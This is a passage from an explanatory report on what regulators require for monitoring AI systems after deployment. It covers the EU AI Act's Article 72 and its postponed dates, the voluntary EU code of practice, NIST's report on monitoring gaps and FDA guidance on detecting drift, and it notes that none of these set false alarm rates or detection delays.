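The comparison is limited because planners make thousands of forecasts and soon learn the actual sales, whereas testers judge a handful of releases. There also seems to be no public test of logged vetoes at any language model developer.

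### What official bodies ask for

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to monitor them after sale. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, a provider must have a written monitoring plan and systematically collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The monitoring must be proportionate to the system's risks.

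These duties are not yet in force. A regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, the rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027 and to those built into products from August 2, 2028. The law firm Steptoe points out that the European Commission no longer has to issue a binding template for monitoring plans. It must instead publish guidance that includes a template by September 2, 2027.

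Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can also sign a voluntary EU code of practice, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. Signatories commit to monitoring their models after release and running light evaluations, which may be automated, at "trigger points" based on, for example, time or user access. They choose these points and must justify them. These commitments could support any of the four designs, but the measure containing them gives no false alarm rate or detection delay.

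In the United States, NIST has so far described the problem but not set requirements. Its March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues lists performance baselines and thresholds as a gap in current practice and detecting drift as a barrier. It also treats the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question. One workshop participant asked where the "Goldilocks" point lies between automated tests and people probing a system by hand.

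The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addressed monitoring in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure these devices' performance in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. Neither document set a required false alarm rate or detection delay. Three FDA employees advised Zhou and colleagues on the scribe study, but the paper states that it is not FDA guidance.

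Article 72 sets no such figures either. It requires monitoring to be proportionate to the risks, but does not otherwise distinguish between a monitoring plan that would catch the rise from 5% to 8% in four days and one that would take six months.
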